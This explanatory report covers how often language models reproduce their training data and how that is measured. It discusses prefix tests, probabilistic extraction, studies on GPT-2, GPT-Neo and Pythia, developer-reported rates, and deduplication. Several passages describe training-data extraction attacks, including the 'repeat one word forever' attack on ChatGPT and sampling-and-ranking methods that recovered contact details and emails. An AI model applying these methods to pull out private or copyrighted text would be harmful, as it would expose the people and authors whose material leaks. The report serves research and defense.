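# How often generative models reproduce their training data, and whether prompt filters prevent it

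## What counts as reproducing training data, and how it is counted

Generative models are programs that produce text, code, images or video after learning from enormous collections of material made by people. Most of their output is new, but some of it copies something in the collection exactly or almost exactly. The copy may be harmless, like a list of the fifty US states in alphabetical order, or it may be a copyrighted newspaper article or a private person's phone number.

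The best-known dispute over such copies began on December 27, 2023, when the *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The newspaper had given OpenAI's GPT-4 model the openings of *Times* articles, and the model had continued with hundreds of words of the originals, changing only a few scattered phrases. OpenAI replied that the *Times* had manipulated its prompts, and called this kind of copying "a rare bug". *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay that explains the technology to lawyers, describes the two sides as talking past each other. The *Times* had shown that copying could happen, while OpenAI was talking about how often it happens to ordinary customers. These are different quantities, and the size of each depends on how it is counted.

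### How a passage comes back whole

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure then picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. This process repeats for each token, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

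The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts them so that the token that actually comes next in real text becomes more probable. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a model trained on plenty of fairy tales and given the phrase "once upon a" might assign "time" a probability of 0.95 and "midnight" a small one, because Poe's "The Raven" opens that way. In greedy decoding, the sampling procedure always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Many products instead draw the next token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often, and a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. The same prompt can then produce a copied article on one try and something different on the next.

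A model reproduces a whole passage when its weights make the right next token very probable at every step of this loop. It does not look up a stored document. The probability of the full passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the passage has about one chance in a quadrillion. At 0.9 per token the chance is about one in 194, and at 0.99 it is about three in five. Ordinary prose leaves many choices open, so a model that has learned only how English works will almost never produce one particular paragraph. Repetition in the training data is a common cause of higher probabilities, since each further copy of a passage makes the same tokens more probable.

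Cooper and Grimmelmann think AI companies are right to say that their models learn "patterns" or "statistical correlations" and do not store texts, but that this settles very little. The fact that "widely" comes before "regarded" in the opening lines of a Douglas Adams novel is also a pattern, and a model that has learned enough such patterns can reproduce the novel.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

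Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Any method of reconstruction counts, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Extraction occurs when a user tries to make the model output such a copy and succeeds. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended, so every extraction is also a regurgitation. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) still quotes this wording in full.

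Memorization is a property of a model's weights and is fixed when training ends, while regurgitation also depends on the prompt, the sampling procedure and any software around the model. A single regurgitated article is therefore good evidence of memorization, but a model that has never regurgitated anything may still have memorized text that no one has found the right prompt to extract. In late 2023, a team led by Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes output long passages of training text, although OpenAI had said that it trained its models to avoid this. As Cooper and Grimmelmann point out, ChatGPT had already memorized the material, and the researchers had only found a way to extract it.

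Given the first paragraphs of an article it was trained on, a language model may produce later paragraphs that the prompt did not contain, though it will normally produce something else if the article was not in its training data. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that such output shows copying. He said that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert its length to binary and then to English, you can "find" today's *New York Times* in it, and asked why not sue the toothpick company. But all the information in Cowen's procedure comes from the person doing the measuring, who could get any text at all from the toothpick.

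The same reasoning excludes text that the model repeats from the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann gave ChatGPT the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and asked for it back. ChatGPT repeated it, and did equally well with a parody they had just written. Neither answer is evidence of memorization, because the words were already in the request.

Measurements of memorization have to exclude text that a chatbot copies from a web page it has just fetched. When a user asks about a news story, a search tool may fetch the article and place its text in the model's input, and the model may then copy paragraphs from it. This looks like regurgitation to the reader, but the words came from the website rather than the model's weights, and the model could have copied them even if its training data had never included the article. A publisher may object equally to both kinds of copying, but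 the distinction also matters for prevention, because changing the training data won't stop a browsing tool from fetching a page.

All three definitions also exclude a new picture that merely resembles something in the training data. For example, someone got OpenAI's image generator to draw Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is instantly recognizable, and the picture may well raise copyright questions, but no such picture existed for the model to memorize. It combined what it had learned about Darth Vader and about bicycle accidents. A copy that does meet one of the definitions is not automatically unlawful, since the text may be out of copyright, licensed, or covered by fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying.

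Whether memorized text is literally "in" the model remains contested. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, a study mostly by Google researchers, insist that models do not contain "bit-wise or code-wise copies" of their training data, and that memorization means only that someone can induce a model to generate close copies. Cooper and Grimmelmann agree that nobody can point to the bytes where a passage is located, but reply that nobody can read a song off the grooves of a record by eye either, and copyright law still treats the record as a copy. The dispute does not affect how memorization is counted, because both sides measure it by prompting the model and comparing its output with the training data.

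### The prefix test

Researchers usually measure reproduction by splitting a passage known to be in the training data into two parts. They give the model the first part, the prefix, and check whether it continues with the second part exactly. Each part is commonly 50 tokens long. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes this prefix test as the standard metric in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models. Fifty tokens of English is about 25 words, longer than a typical sentence, and researchers chose that length because a match that long is very unlikely to be luck.

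The standard prefix test uses greedy decoding and gives a yes-or-no result. It takes little compute to run on many thousands of passages, but the result is crude, partly because the test requires an exact match. For example, the result is "no" in a case that Cooper and Grimmelmann reprint, where a model reproduces two full sentences of an encyclopedia entry on a sea snail and then writes the heading "Description" instead of "Distribution".

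Greedy decoding can also miss passages that a model is able to reproduce. Hayes and colleagues followed one passage token by token through Pythia 12B, an openly released research model with 12 billion weights. The model ranked the correct token first for each of the first 36 tokens of the continuation, but it ranked the correct 37th token second. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token, the output diverged from the original, and the test came out negative. Once the correct 37th token was in place, the model ranked every remaining token of the original first. When the researchers instead sampled at random from the likely tokens, the whole continuation had a 16.2% probability of appearing on any one attempt, so a user would need about six attempts on average to get it.

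Their remedy is to replace the yes or no with a probability. Call the chance that one attempt reproduces the continuation q. One attempt fails with probability 1−q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1−q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If every correct token in a 50-token continuation has a probability of 0.9, then q is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success passes one half after 135 attempts and nine tenths after 446. That is a lot of attempts for a person typing into a chat window, but a script can make them quickly, and a service with millions of users may receive a common prompt that often without anybody trying to extract anything.

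A test using greedy decoding would count this same passage as reproduced, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the top choice. The standard test can therefore miss passages that a user would get after many tries, and count passages that a user who tries only a few times would hardly ever see.

A researcher can measure q by running the whole original passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens, which avoids thousands of attempts. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 Wikipedia passages by also generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the two methods agreed.

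They then applied it to 10,000 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose internal mail became a public dataset and part of several models' training data. With the smaller Pythia 2.8B, the greedy test extracted 1.3% of the emails. With random sampling and unlimited attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. It goes no higher because their sampling procedure only considers the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, so some passages can never come out. But if an email counts as extractable only when the user has at least an even chance of getting it, the sampled rate takes about 17 attempts to reach the greedy rate. The choice of test can even change which model has the higher extraction rate. The greedy test extracted more of the emails from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but the probabilistic test extracted more from GPT-Neo.

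Given enough attempts, a model might produce a text it was never trained on. Hayes and colleagues tested for this with 10,000 emails from a spam collection that the model had not seen. When they required a 90% chance of success and allowed 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of the unseen emails met this threshold, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. Luck or the predictability of some emails therefore explains a few matches at that extreme, but not most of them.

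### Denominators and match length

People who quote rates of copying divide by very different things, so the same events can produce very different rates. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 conversations containing 100,000 replies and finds 20 replies with a long copied passage, spread over 10 conversations. Copying then occurs in 0.1% of conversations and 0.02% of replies. If users asked for a protected text in only 12 conversations, including all 10 with copies, the rate among those conversations is 83%. If the copied passages come from five articles out of a million in the training data, the share of works affected is 0.0005%.

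The right measure depends on what somebody wants to know. An operator counting from ChatGPT's logs would naturally divide by the number of conversations or replies, which gives a rate for ordinary use. That rate depends as much on what people ask for as on what the model has memorized, so it would fall if a million new users arrived wanting help with spreadsheets, even if the model stayed the same. A prefix test divides by the number of training passages, so user requests don't affect the result, but it doesn't show whether anyone would ever type those prefixes. A novelist will mostly care how much of one work the model reproduces, perhaps with small errors, which is what book-length studies such as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) examine.

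A small percentage can also mean a large count. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite an experiment in which researchers generated a billion tokens from a Meta Llama model with 65 billion weights and reported an extraction rate of 0.789%, which came to 2,934,762 different 50-token sequences.

A rate per training passage gives a software licence notice the same weight as a page of a memoir, even though the two are not equally important. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which ran a shorter prefix test on the small open model OLMo-2-1B, found many memorized documents, and software licences and other boilerplate were prominent among them. The rate also depends on which passages are sampled. The Enron figures above are rates for Enron emails, and Hayes and colleagues warn that they may not hold for the rest of the training data.

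The measured rate also depends on the minimum length of a match. If each token has a 0.9 chance of matching, a model reproduces a 25-token continuation about once in 14 attempts, a 50-token one about once in 194, and a 100-token one about once in 38,000. The choice of threshold can therefore change the rate for the same model by a factor of thousands. Carlini and colleagues, whose studies shaped much of this work, used 50-token continuations with prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens, while the Pythia paper used 32 tokens for each. Checks for overlap between test questions and training data use even shorter matches, down to 8 tokens for Meta's Llama 3. A threshold that is too short counts many stock phrases, while a long one that requires exact matches misses a copied page with one word changed in every sentence.

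Copyright law sets no fixed length at which copying becomes infringement. One American court found that the phrase "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the copyright in the film. Another held that the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" was too slight to protect. A 50-token match is only a reasonable convention for ruling out coincidence.

### When a model completes text it never saw

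If a model continues a long, distinctive passage word for word in the prefix test, the passage was usually, but not always, in its training data.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested the inference directly in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half a model could complete from the first. The model with 1.6 billion weights, which supplied most of their results, completed 151,598 such sequences. They deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the training data, then trained a new model from scratch on what was left. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

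Near-duplicates explain most of this. They are common on the web, and a search for exact copies misses a famous quotation with a different comma. When the researchers checked a random sample of the sequences that models still reproduced, they found close variants of every one in the training data. They also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target sequence. Models still reproduced about 1% of the sequences, but many of these were patterns anybody could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model independently producing someone else's paragraph.

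In a second experiment, the researchers produced this effect deliberately. They took texts too recent to be in the models' training data, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, either by replacing tokens with random ones or by switching letters between upper and lower case. No damaged version shared a long run of tokens with the original. After a little further training on these versions, models could often write out the original. Even the smallest model tested could do so when half of the tokens had been replaced.

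Liu and colleagues therefore separate completion from extraction. Completion means that the model produced the text. Extraction, as machine-learning researchers use the word, also requires showing that the text was in the training data, which outsiders often cannot check because companies keep the data private. A long match is still strong evidence that the passage, or something very close to it, was there. But it cannot establish that the developer copied a particular file from a particular website, which may be the point at issue in a lawsuit. The same finding is also a problem for developers, because deleting a work from the training data may leave behind quotations, excerpts and slightly altered copies.

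### Where a safeguard can act

Memorized text passes through several stages before a user sees it, and a developer or operator can intervene at each one.

- At the level of the training data, the developer removes repeated, private or protected material before training starts.
- A change to the training method alters how the model learns from the data it does get, for example by leaving some tokens of each passage out of the score that training tries to improve.
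- Refusal training comes after the main training run and teaches the model to decline certain requests.
- A system instruction is text that the operator places ahead of the user's request, such as an order not to reproduce copyrighted works.
- A prompt filter checks the user's request before the model answers, and blocks or rewrites it.
- An output filter checks what the model has generated, and blocks or changes text or images that match protected material.

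System instructions, prompt filters and output filters can keep memorized text from reaching the user, but they don't remove it from the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these instructions and filters.

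## GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia: size, repetition and prompt length

Researchers can run the prefix test on any model whose weights and training data are both public, so most of what they know about the causes of memorization comes from open research models. But the work started with GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had released without the training data. That data was 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users linked to. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by present standards.

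*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) found that GPT-2 could reproduce some passages of its training text word for word, even though on average it predicted that text only slightly better than new text. Few people had expected GPT-2 to copy much, because the usual view was that models memorize when they overfit, which means that they predict their training text much better than new text.

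### 604 passages from GPT-2

The researchers generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, in three sets of 200,000. One set started from an empty prompt and often produced the same text, with several hundred samples repeating the user guidelines of a single video-streaming site. To get more variety, the researchers started the samples in another set at a very high temperature and lowered it to normal over the first 20 tokens. These samples opened in unusual ways but could still continue a memorized passage once they had begun one. The remaining set started from 5 to 10 tokens of text collected from the web.

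The researchers then had to guess which samples were copies. Ranking the samples by probability alone worked badly, because GPT-2 also gave a high probability to junk such as "I love you" repeated many times. It worked better to compare GPT-2's probability with how well the file compressor zlib shrank the text. Zlib shrinks repetitive text far more than it shrinks a news report or a string of random characters, so a text that GPT-2 predicted well and zlib compressed badly was probably memorized. Other rankings compared GPT-2's predictions with those of smaller versions of GPT-2, or with its own predictions for the same text in lower case.

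The researchers combined three sets of samples with six rankings and took 100 highly ranked samples from each of the 18 combinations. They searched the web for the text of these 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the training data. Of the 1,800, 604 were training text. The best combination, web prompts ranked with zlib, produced 67 copies among its 100 candidates, and the worst produced 3. News reports were the largest group of copies, followed by log files, and others included licences, source code and people's contact details. The researchers made some copies much longer by letting the model continue, and in one case recovered a source-code file of 1,450 lines.

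A third of the candidates were copies, but that figure only measures how well the rankings picked out copies. The 604 copies are 0.1% of all 600,000 samples, a rate Carlini and colleagues considered far too low because they had inspected so few of the samples. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) confirmed that it was too low, reporting 165,628 different memorized 50-token sequences from the same model.

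The GPT-2 researchers also found a natural experiment on repetition. One page in the training data listed Reddit links, some of them hundreds of times. The researchers prompted each model with the opening that these links shared and generated 10,000 continuations. The largest GPT-2 produced every link that appeared at least 33 times, but missed links that appeared 17 times. The medium version, with 345 million weights, produced half as many links as the largest, and the smallest produced none.

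The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT-2 correctly produced the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159", and 799 digits when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

### Half a million passages from the Pile

One web page and one famous number are limited evidence for a general conclusion. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured the same three influences (model size, repetition and prompt length) on a large scale. They used GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, the largest called GPT-J. All four were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of books, code and web pages, so the researchers could count how often each passage appeared.

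Testing the whole Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, and a random sample small enough to test would have contained hardly any heavily repeated passages. The researchers therefore grouped passages by length, from 50 to 500 tokens, and by number of copies, in ranges such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861. They drew 1,000 passages from each group, about 500,000 in total. They then ran the prefix test on each model, using all but the last 50 tokens of each passage as the prompt.

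All three relations turned out to be roughly log-linear. This means that each time the model size, the number of copies or the prompt length is multiplied by some factor, the share of passages reproduced rises by a fixed number of percentage points. For model size, the rise was 19 points for every tenfold increase. If M₀ is the percentage that a model with N₀ weights reproduces, a model from the same family with N weights reproduces about

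M = M₀ + 19 × log₁₀(N / N₀).

The model with 1.3 billion weights reproduced 40% of the sample. GPT-J is 4.6 times larger, and the logarithm of 4.6 is 0.66, so the formula adds about 13 points and predicts 53%. For the smallest model, about a tenth the size of the 1.3-billion model, it predicts 21%. Doubling a model's size adds just under 6 points. The formula fitted these four models almost perfectly, but it can't hold beyond about 1.9 trillion weights, where it reaches 100%.

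Repetition also had a strong effect. The models seldom reproduced passages that appeared only a few times, but the model with 2.7 billion weights, given 150 tokens of prompt, reproduced 53.6% of those that appeared 100 times. Longer prompts increased reproduction as well. GPT-J reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, an average of about 10 percentage points more each time the prompt length doubled.

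Some memorized text only comes out after a long, exact prompt, which makes a model hard to audit without the training data those prompts come from. Researchers had earlier found 273 memorized copies in GPT-2 using short web prompts. They couldn't reliably regenerate any of them by using the same prompts again, but nearly all came back when they supplied all the text before the memorized part. The same finding is reassuring for ordinary use, because few users paste in hundreds of words of a document and ask for the rest.

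### How much of this is memorization?

A larger model is also better at predicting text, so it might complete more passages without having memorized more of them. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. Larger versions of GPT-2 did hardly better than smaller ones. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

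*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses this kind of control. For the open model OLMo 2, it sets the threshold for memorization using 4,988 passages from outside the training data, so that only about 0.08% of unseen text should pass by chance. When the tests were equally strict, 50-token continuations gave a higher memorization rate than 10-token ones. This is probably because models can often guess short continuations, so a short one needs a much higher probability to count as evidence.

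The sample behind the 40% and 53% figures above deliberately included far more repeated text than the Pile does, so those figures don't estimate how much of the Pile these models memorized. To estimate that, Carlini and colleagues drew 100,000 passages at random. When the passages were 1,000 tokens long, GPT-J reproduced the last 50 tokens of 7% of them, compared with 4% for the smallest GPT-Neo model and 2% for GPT-2. They concluded that at least 1% of the Pile could be extracted from GPT-J but not from GPT-2.

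Their results for other model families show that size alone doesn't predict much about how often a model reproduces its training data. Meta trained its OPT models on data that overlapped with the Pile, but removed duplicates first. An OPT model with 66 billion weights reproduced less of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. Either the cleaner data reduced memorization, or OPT had memorized other text that the test didn't cover, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

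Repetition does not perfectly predict reproduction either. Google's T5 models, which learn to fill in missing tokens, reproduced passages with 138 to 158 copies more easily than passages with 159 to 196. Many passages in the less repeated group were mostly blank space.

### When in training a passage appears

The order of training data seemed to make little difference to how much the Pythia models memorized. These models, from the research group EleutherAI, all saw the same data in the same public order, which made it possible to test this. *Pythia* (2023) reports a test on the first 64 tokens of every training sequence. The number of memorized sequences per batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that events produce when they occur at random at a constant rate. If order mattered, memorized sequences should have been more common in some parts of training than in others.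 Had the models forgotten what they saw early in training, developers could have limited memorization by putting sensitive text first.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked Pythia's memorized passages token by token and found that much of the learning happened before step 20,000 of about 143,000 training steps. The standard prefix test, which requires an exact match, detects the memorization later.

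These observations are of text that happened to be in the data, so it is hard to know whether a model reproduces a sentence because the sentence appeared often or because it is easy to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by planting text themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the data. They chose at random whether to insert each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They had already removed documents that matched the planted texts, so they knew the true number of copies.

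One of their tests checked whether planted passages can be identified by the probability a model gives them. The score is the chance that a planted passage gets a higher probability than a similar passage that was left out, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For passages from little-read books, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 0.54 after one copy, 0.56 after four, 0.73 after 16 and over 0.99 after 64. Models need more copies to reproduce a passage exactly than to give it a higher probability. With Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller collection showed a measurable difference in probability after four copies, but in exact reproduction only after 16.

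Wei and colleagues also found that a text with the same number of copies left a weaker trace in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in models trained on 100 billion. They call this dilution and recommend it alongside deduplication, the removal of repeated text from the training data. As in GPT-Neo, the larger model memorized text after fewer copies.

Hubble's result on timing differs from Pythia's, probably because of where the other copies of a passage were. When Hubble inserted all the copies in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When it inserted them all in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. A passage that Pythia memorized may well have had further copies scattered through the data, so we could learn little from the position of any one copy. In Hubble, the early text did not appear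 again, and the model had three quarters of its training left in which to forget it.

It is unclear how far developers can rely on forgetting. Wei and colleagues tested it only on models with 1 billion weights, and a developer would need to know which text is sensitive before training starts. Further training on a similar mixture may also do little. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined Comma, an open model trained on 2 trillion tokens, and a successor trained on 30 billion more, a third of them from the original collection. When the models were prompted with openings from that collection, 13.6% of Comma's outputs and 11.4% of the successor's contained a copied stretch of at least 50 tokens. The share of outputs that matched the prompted document's own continuation changed little, from 2.15% to 1.93%.

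### Whether a model is too small to store its training data

People who doubt that models memorize much often argue that the models are too small to hold all their training data. One version of Llama 3, for example, has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 tokens for every weight.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorization in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens, so that general knowledge of language could not help the models predict them. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 11 bits to specify, and a sequence of 64 tokens took 704. A model that has stored a sequence predicts its tokens with high probability, so fewer bits are needed to specify them. The number of bits saved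 is the amount the model has memorized.

As the researchers increased the number of random sequences, the total savings rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, they levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 of the sequences, or 3.65 bits per weight. Across their models, the estimate was about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

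Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that used invented facts and found about 2 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' random-data method with its own small models and found about 0.8 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token, or a tenth of a bit for a 50-token passage, which is far too little to reproduce it. A second experiment by Morris and colleagues supports this conclusion for the average passage. They trained models on web text with all duplicates carefully removed. As they added more text, the share of training passages they could extract fell until it matched the share for passages that were not in the training data.

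But a model need not spread its capacity evenly. Suppose a novel is 200,000 tokens long, and a model that knows English but not the novel needs 3 bits to specify each token. The whole novel then takes 600,000 bits, about 0.002% of what the 8-billion model can hold. If the model stores nothing else, it has room for 48,000 such novels, or more than 10,000 even at 0.8 bits per weight. If it memorized 1,000 of them completely, they would make up only 0.0013% of its training tokens. Testing random passages from the training data would then give a rate very close to zero, even though the novelists would have reason to complain.

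The GPT-Neo and Hubble results suggest that works with many copies in the data would get this space. This has happened with real books, at least in larger models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports that the versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights appear to have memorized a few entire books.

Repetition also explains how GPT-J could have memorized 1% of the Pile, which seems to be more than its weights can hold. One percent of the Pile is about 8 gigabytes, while 6 billion weights at 3.6 bits each hold 2.7 gigabytes. However, the 1% counts every copy of a repeated passage, and the model only has to store the passage once. It also needs fewer bits to store text that is partly predictable.

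### The rates that developers publish

Several developers now include a memorization rate in the technical reports on their models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, had an average rate of 1.13% in a 50-token test and 3.91% in a 1,000-token test. Meta sampled passages that appeared with different frequencies in the training data, counted an output as memorized if it contained the exact continuation, and weighted the results to reflect the data as a whole. It calls these rates low and roughly the same as those of Llama 2 models of equal size.

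Google reports that its 2025 models reproduce their training data much less often than its earlier ones. *Gemma* (2024) put the rate for the first Gemma models, Google's open-weight family, at about the level of its older PaLM models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) described a "much lower rate" than for any earlier Gemma or Gemini model, and used a logarithmic axis to fit them all on one chart. Google used the standard 50-token prefix test on passages drawn evenly from the different parts of the training data. The Gemma 3 versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights had nearly the same rate, and only the 1-billion version had a lower one, so size made much less difference than it had in GPT-Neo. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a similar drop for Google's main commercial models, from the same kind of test on more than 700,000 documents.

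Google also counts near-verbatim copies, in which up to 10% of the continuation may differ. Including them raised the count by about half for the first Gemma models. In Gemma 3, they outnumbered exact copies by roughly 24 to 1. Google says that near-verbatim copying has also declined over time, but exact copying has declined much faster. Counting only exact matches would therefore overstate the progress and miss most of the copying that remains.

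The Meta and Google figures can't be compared with each other, since the two companies test different passages from different training data.

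## Removing duplicates from the training data

Since models mostly reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, an obvious remedy is to delete the extra copies before training. Developers have other reasons to do this. Repeated text wastes computing time, and a passage that appears in both the training data and the test data makes a model look better than it is. But it is hard to find the copies in a collection too large for anyone to read, and to decide how similar two texts must be to count as copies.

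In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues worked mainly with C4, a public collection of 360 million web documents built to train Google's T5 models. C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence about wedding design still appeared 61,036 times.

### Two ways to find copies

Checking every pair of documents in C4 would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons, so Lee and colleagues needed faster methods. To find exact copies, they joined all the documents into one sequence and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. If the whole collection were the word "banana", the sorted list would be "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Entries that begin alike end up next to each other, so a program can find repeats by checking whether neighbouring entries share their first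 50 tokens. When two documents share a stretch that long, the program deletes it from one of them. A machine with 96 processor cores sorted C4 in under 12 hours and removed the repeats in less than another hour.

Matches of under 10 tokens are common in ordinary English, but when the researchers read through matches of 25 tokens, they found no coincidences. To be safe, they doubled that length and set the minimum match at 50 tokens.

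Exact search works badly on pages generated from a template. Two pages in C4, one advertising flights from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik, used the same sentences with different places, dates and numbers. These differences split the matching text into pieces too short to count as duplicates.

The second method therefore compares whole documents. It lists every run of five consecutive words in each document, and divides the number of runs two documents share by the number of different runs found in either. Call the result s. To avoid calculating s for every pair, a technique called MinHash reduces each document to 9,000 numbers, chosen so that two documents agree on any one of them with probability s. The numbers form 450 groups of 20, and a pair goes forward for a closer check only if it agrees on all 20 numbers in at least one group. The probability of that is

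1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

The chance that a pair goes forward rises steeply with s, from less than 2% at s = 0.6 to about 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8. The program then compares the remaining pairs directly and treats two documents as duplicates if s is above 0.8 and editing one into the other would change less than a fifth of the tokens.

In C4, 7.18% of tokens belonged to a sequence of at least 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere, and 3.04% of documents were near-duplicates. The rates were much higher in RealNews, a collection of news articles, at 19.4% of tokens and 13.63% of documents, partly because many sites publish the same article with slightly different formatting. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but the largest contained 250,933 documents.

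### How much less the models copied

Lee and colleagues trained one model with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that were part of a copied stretch at least 50 tokens long.

After one pass through the data, the original model copied 1.93% of its output from the training data. Removing near-duplicate documents reduced this tenfold, to 0.19%, and removing exact repeats reduced it fourteenfold, to 0.14%. After a second pass the reductions were smaller, about sixfold and ninefold, perhaps because the model had seen every remaining text again. The models trained on the deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the original model, and sometimes better.

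Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that regeneration rises much faster than the number of copies. A model generates a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy. This is why deleting 7% of the tokens could remove more than 90% of the copying.

Suppose a collection has a million passages that appear once and 1,000 passages that appear ten times each, so the repeated passages make up about 1% of the text. If a model reproduces each single passage at a rate of 1 and each repeated passage at a rate of 1,000, both groups contribute 1,000,000, and 1% of the text accounts for half of the copying. Deleting nine of every ten copies of the repeated passages reduces their contribution to 1,000. The total falls by about half, and almost all of the remaining copying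 comes from passages that never had a duplicate.

Real web collections contain passages that appear thousands of times, so the effect there is larger. In a million samples from a model trained without deduplication, Kandpal and colleagues counted 1,427,212 training sequences. For a model trained with deduplication, they counted 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

These measurements all used text that the model generated without a prompt. Deduplication reduces copying less when the prompt is the start of a training passage. Carlini and colleagues ran the prefix test on the models that Lee's team had trained. Among passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original C4, the model trained without deduplication reproduced 3.6%, and the model trained with exact repeats removed reproduced 1.2%. Deduplication didn't help for passages with more than about 100 copies, and Carlini and colleagues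 suspect that the cleaning had missed many altered copies of them.

Unprompted copying fell tenfold while prompted copying of the most repeated text did not fall, probably because deduplication makes a model much less likely to begin a passage on its own. In the prefix test, the prompt supplies the beginning, so the model doesn't have to produce it.

### Passages that appear only once

Deduplication leaves one copy of everything, and a model may memorize that copy. The Hubble experiments and those of Morris and colleagues suggest this is uncommon, but models memorize some passages that appear only once in their training data.

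A low rate of reproduction per passage also matters less to the person whose passage is reproduced. Lee and colleagues note that deduplication can't make it safe to train on bank passwords or medical records, since it doesn't remove a password that appears only once. They add that credits and attributions often repeat across documents, so deleting repeated text can remove the author's name and leave the content.

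### Near-copies and mosaic memory

It is also hard to be sure that a passage appears only once. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied this problem in *Mosaic Memory* through "copyright traps". Earlier researchers had proposed that writers hide these unique sentences, repeated many times, in their web pages so that they could later show that a model had trained on the page. Deduplication would delete the repeats and spoil the trap, so Shilov and colleagues asked whether slightly different versions would work instead.

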